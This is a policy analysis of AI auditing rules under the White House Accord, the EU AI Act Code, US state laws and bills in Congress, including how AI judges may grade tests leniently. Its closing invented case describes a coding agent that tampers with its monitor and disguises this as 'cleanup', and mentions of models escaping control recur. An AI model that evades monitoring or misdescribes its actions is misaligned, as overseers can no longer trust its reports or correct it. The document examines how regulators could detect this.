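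The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant after a bad report, while under the accord a bad report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Honest audits might therefore inform directors without changing what the company does. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes together, so their experiment can't show how well any one of them would work alone.

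### Standards for the auditors

Audit firms have asked for rules too. In her Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), published by Federal News Network and written by an auditor at A-LIGN, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from a larger audit market, but the argument is sound, because the cheapest and most lenient reviewers have an advantage if companies can call any review an independent audit.

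AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems (level 1) to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (level 4). AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also wants audits to cover models used only inside a company and the company's security and decision-making.

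Levels like these would make the accord's third layer much easier to interpret. At present, a week spent reading a company's documents and a year of independent tests could both count as an assessment.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. METR's proposals from October include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For studies of unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

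These proposals mainly address the company's influence over the auditor. A standard could also address the auditor's dependence on AI by requiring each report to state which evidence came from a model, which model produced it, and who ran it. The auditor would also have to recheck a random sample of that evidence using people or another developer's model, and report how often the results differed.

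Another inexpensive improvement would be for the board committee to hire the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. Public companies in the United States already do this with their financial auditors. The accord gives the committee the auditor's reports but leaves open who appoints the auditor. The committee would still represent the company, but its members don't have to meet a launch date.

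### For and against the accord

The best argument for the accord is speed. Companies agreed to have an auditor in place about three months after signing, while a law could take years. The accord also sets common expectations for six companies that had made different promises, or none, and gives the board responsibility for the results. The National Law Review suggests that a general duty to have controls and test them could stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is an advantage when, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

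The accord also marks a political change. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, and his former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Trump has now endorsed such assessments in writing, and the accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the most important part of the accord may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards. Competitors that agree to slow down or hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and four of the companies have already been sued on those grounds. Government backing for the meetings might reduce that risk, though the accord does not explicitly grant an antitrust exemption.

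But the Center also finds that the accord adds little to what leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced outside evaluators before signing. The accord may do more to change the behavior of the other four companies, which have said less about who will check their work.

The main objection to the accord is that no agency enforces it and no standard defines success. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow question, keep the report private and truthfully announce that an independent auditor had assessed its controls. Customers and legislators might then trust the company more without having better reason to. Four companies have yet to name an auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for any that miss the December 31 deadline.

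## What the law requires in the European Union and the United States

A developer that ignores the White House Accord faces no penalty. The European Union and several US states have laws that carry fines, but most of these laws leave the testing to the developer. Only the EU lets an authority demand access to a model and test it.

Congress has not passed a federal AI law, so the last two rows of this table describe proposals:

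| Law or bill | Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Who chooses and pays them? | Can an authority get access or run tests? | Penalty for a false report | Rule on evaluations by the developer's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed the Code, with two exceptions | The developer chooses; evaluators may not depend on it financially | Yes, including the weights; it can also appoint experts | Up to 3% of worldwide sales | Developer must report how it scored its tests and how it uses the model to evaluate others |
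| California, SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses any | No | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The developer, if it uses any | No testing program, but a regulator can write rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yearly audit of compliance, which need not include tests of the model | The developer; auditors must be free of financial conflicts | State officials receive the audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
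| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, periodically | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Evaluators report imminent dangers; a court can suspend a model | Unclear | None known |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, by the Energy Department | The government | Yes, including code, training data and weights | Daily fines for violations | None known |

### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

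The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because such models could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the voluntary code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, but the detailed rule is in the Code.

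The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the external test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To show this, the developer needs the new model's benchmark scores to be no higher than the older model's, so the exception suits minor updates better than a new flagship. A developer can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

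The developer chooses the evaluator, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The Code does not forbid the developer from paying the evaluator, as long as the fees don't make the evaluator dependent.

The Code's terms for testing are fairly generous. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, while the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the developer may not store or analyze their test conversations without permission. The Code also provides for outside evaluators to get free access after release, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

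The Code also comes closest of these laws to addressing AI judges. Before release, a signatory prepares a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must explain how it scored its tests, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe how it has used the model "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

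That last requirement covers the model that the report is about. If Mythos 5 judges Mythos 5.1, its work as a judge belongs in the report on Mythos 5, and the report on Mythos 5.1 need only mention it when explaining the scores. The Code does not forbid using a judge from the same model family or require the developer to measure how often its judge is wrong. But it calls for accurate tests and suggests repeating them under different conditions, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for such a measurement.

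The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information does not establish whether the developer complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

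The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows this access to include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. UK testers have to negotiate for such access.

These powers could do much to stop a developer from watching the tests. However, they do not give the AI Office its own chips, so it might still have to run the model on the developer's machines.

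The Commission selects the experts, normally through an open call, and can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Commission says it pays panel members under its own rules. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers from at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with companies they would be evaluating. These agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but they may make some of the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint.

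If a model fails, the AI Office can require the developer to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In an emergency, the Commission can block a release on preliminary evidence of a violation. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also reopen a closed case if its decision relied on such information.

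### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires disclosure rather than the outside audits that broader proposals from 2024 would have mandated (Silberman and Craig, 2025). The largest developers must publish a safety framework and issue a report with each new model. The report summarizes the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part, and a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

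Developers also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual sales of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely trusts a lenient AI judge may therefore publish a wrong figure without breaking the law.

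New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for frameworks and model reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad power to write and enforce rules. It might, for example, require developers to name the models that graded their tests. The original text allowed fines of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul announced lower limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

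Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits. Its SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires them from 2028 for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors need expertise in the safety of such models and must assess the developer's internal controls, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer hires the auditor and must publish a summary and a redacted report.

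An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer substantially complies with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. If that framework provides for the developer's own model to grade tests, grading them that way complies. The audit therefore resembles the third layer of the White House Accord, but adds publication and a penalty.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. OpenAI called it one of the strongest in the country, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The three state laws apply to any large developer whose models people in those states can use, so in practice they cover most of the industry.

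### The bills in Congress

Anthropic's draft bill would require leading developers to have their models independently evaluated. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

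The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

Even with a ban on fees tied to results, an evaluator would want to keep its client, and the draft as reported would apparently let the developer choose another evaluator from the register. The draft would also override state rules on outside audits, risk disclosures and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The Illinois audits could therefore never take place.

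Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced that act in the House in the summer of 2026. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

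A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest on testing. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them, and to hand over the code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have no say in who ran the government's tests. The department would need staff, chips and security to run them, and one program would hold several companies' most valuable secrets.

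This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Supporters of any bill that has not passed by then will have to introduce it again.

### How authorities have used their powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information at the end of that month. In some, it asked developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

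In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On November 6, it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

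Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers. An investigation could increase tensions with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

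Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said the EU would not apply the rules during tests but would if a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the AI Office might act on an escape but find it harder to intervene in the tests that should have predicted it.

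California does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has been the most active US authority. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered safety failures, safeguards, privacy and promotional material. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

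The FTC's inquiry does not depend on any AI law, and the agency can obtain internal records that no system card contains. But the agency usually asks whether a company misled or harmed its customers, and a poor safety test does not always do either. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

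### Can regulators do this work?

When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time.

The European Commission has since set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Panel members can identify a weak test and recommend an investigation, but somebody still has to run thousands of sessions and read the results. The Commission's power to hire outside experts helps more, if enough of them have no recent ties to developers.

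Rules can also become outdated quickly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. The three US states use a threshold ten times as high, which analysts expect about 30 models to exceed by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

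The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations instead of naming particular tests, so that the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission can also change the threshold. But a flexible standard gives companies more room to argue that they comply. If every leading developer grades its models with a model from the same family, each can call this practice the state of the art.

In Illinois, the industry group TechNet objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This objection holds for questions such as whether a risk is acceptable, but it applies less to whether a judge model's scores match those of careful human readers, which an auditor can measure.

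Officials may also grow too close to the companies they supervise. The Code's drafters advised the Commission to follow the recruitment approach of the UK institute, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This would improve the regulator's skills, but people who know a company's methods well may share its assumptions, and some may hope to return to work there. Declarations of interest and the check on recent contracts address financial ties better than they address shared assumptions.

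A regulator short of staff will also want AI to help read transcripts. The July regulation sets no rule on which models its experts may use, so they could be using Claude to grade Claude again. The Commission could prevent this by requiring experts to use another developer's model as the judge and run it on their own computers.

### An invented case: who would notice a lenient judge?

Suppose the office assistant's figures came from a more serious test, which measures whether a coding agent interferes with the software that monitors it. The agent does so openly in 5 of 500 sessions, and in another 15 it narrows what the monitor records and describes this as "cleanup". The judge, which is the developer's previous model, accepts that description and doesn't count those 15 sessions. The system card therefore reports a rate of 1%, below the 2% that the developer's framework allows, when the actual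 rate is 4%.

In Europe, the developer gives its report to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office allows a delay. The developer states in the report that an AI model scored the sessions, and includes five random transcripts. There is only a 14% chance that the five include a misjudged session.

The AI Office can ask for more samples. With 100 random transcripts, the chance of including at least one misjudged session rises to 97%, and the average number is three. An official still has to read the transcripts closely enough to notice that the "cleanup" left the monitor unable to detect some activity.

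If the official does notice, this would probably lead first to an informal discussion, which the European Commission describes as its first tool of choice. The AI Office could then formally demand all 500 transcripts with their scores and the judge's instructions. Regrading them with another developer's model would cost about $300, at the earlier estimate of $0.60 per session. If the developer disputed the result, the AI Office could use its access powers to repeat the test with its own investigator and judge.

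At 4%, the developer would have exceeded its own limit, and under the Code it could not keep selling the model without reducing the risk. A fine would depend on whether the developer had been negligent, for example by never comparing the judge with human readers. By then, customers might have been using the agent for months.

California's attorney general would see the same system card as everyone else, and would most likely learn of the error from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a problem. If internal messages showed that the developer knew about the 15 sessions, the 1% figure could count as a misleading statement, as long as it concerned a catastrophic risk. If nobody knew, the good-faith exemption would probably protect the developer.

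New York's new office would be in a similar position unless it wrote stricter rules. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor reviewing a developer's internal controls could ask how the developer knows that its AI judge is accurate. A thorough auditor would report that the developer doesn't know, while a less thorough one would confirm that the developer had run all the tests it promised in its framework.

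Under Anthropic's draft, a registered evaluator that discovered the interference in its own tests would have to alert the Commerce Department only if it considered the danger imminent and large enough. A 4% rate of tampering in simulated sessions probably would not qualify.

The FTC could demand the transcripts and any messages about the judge. It would then have to show that the 1% figure deceived customers, which would be easier if the developer had used the figure in its advertising.
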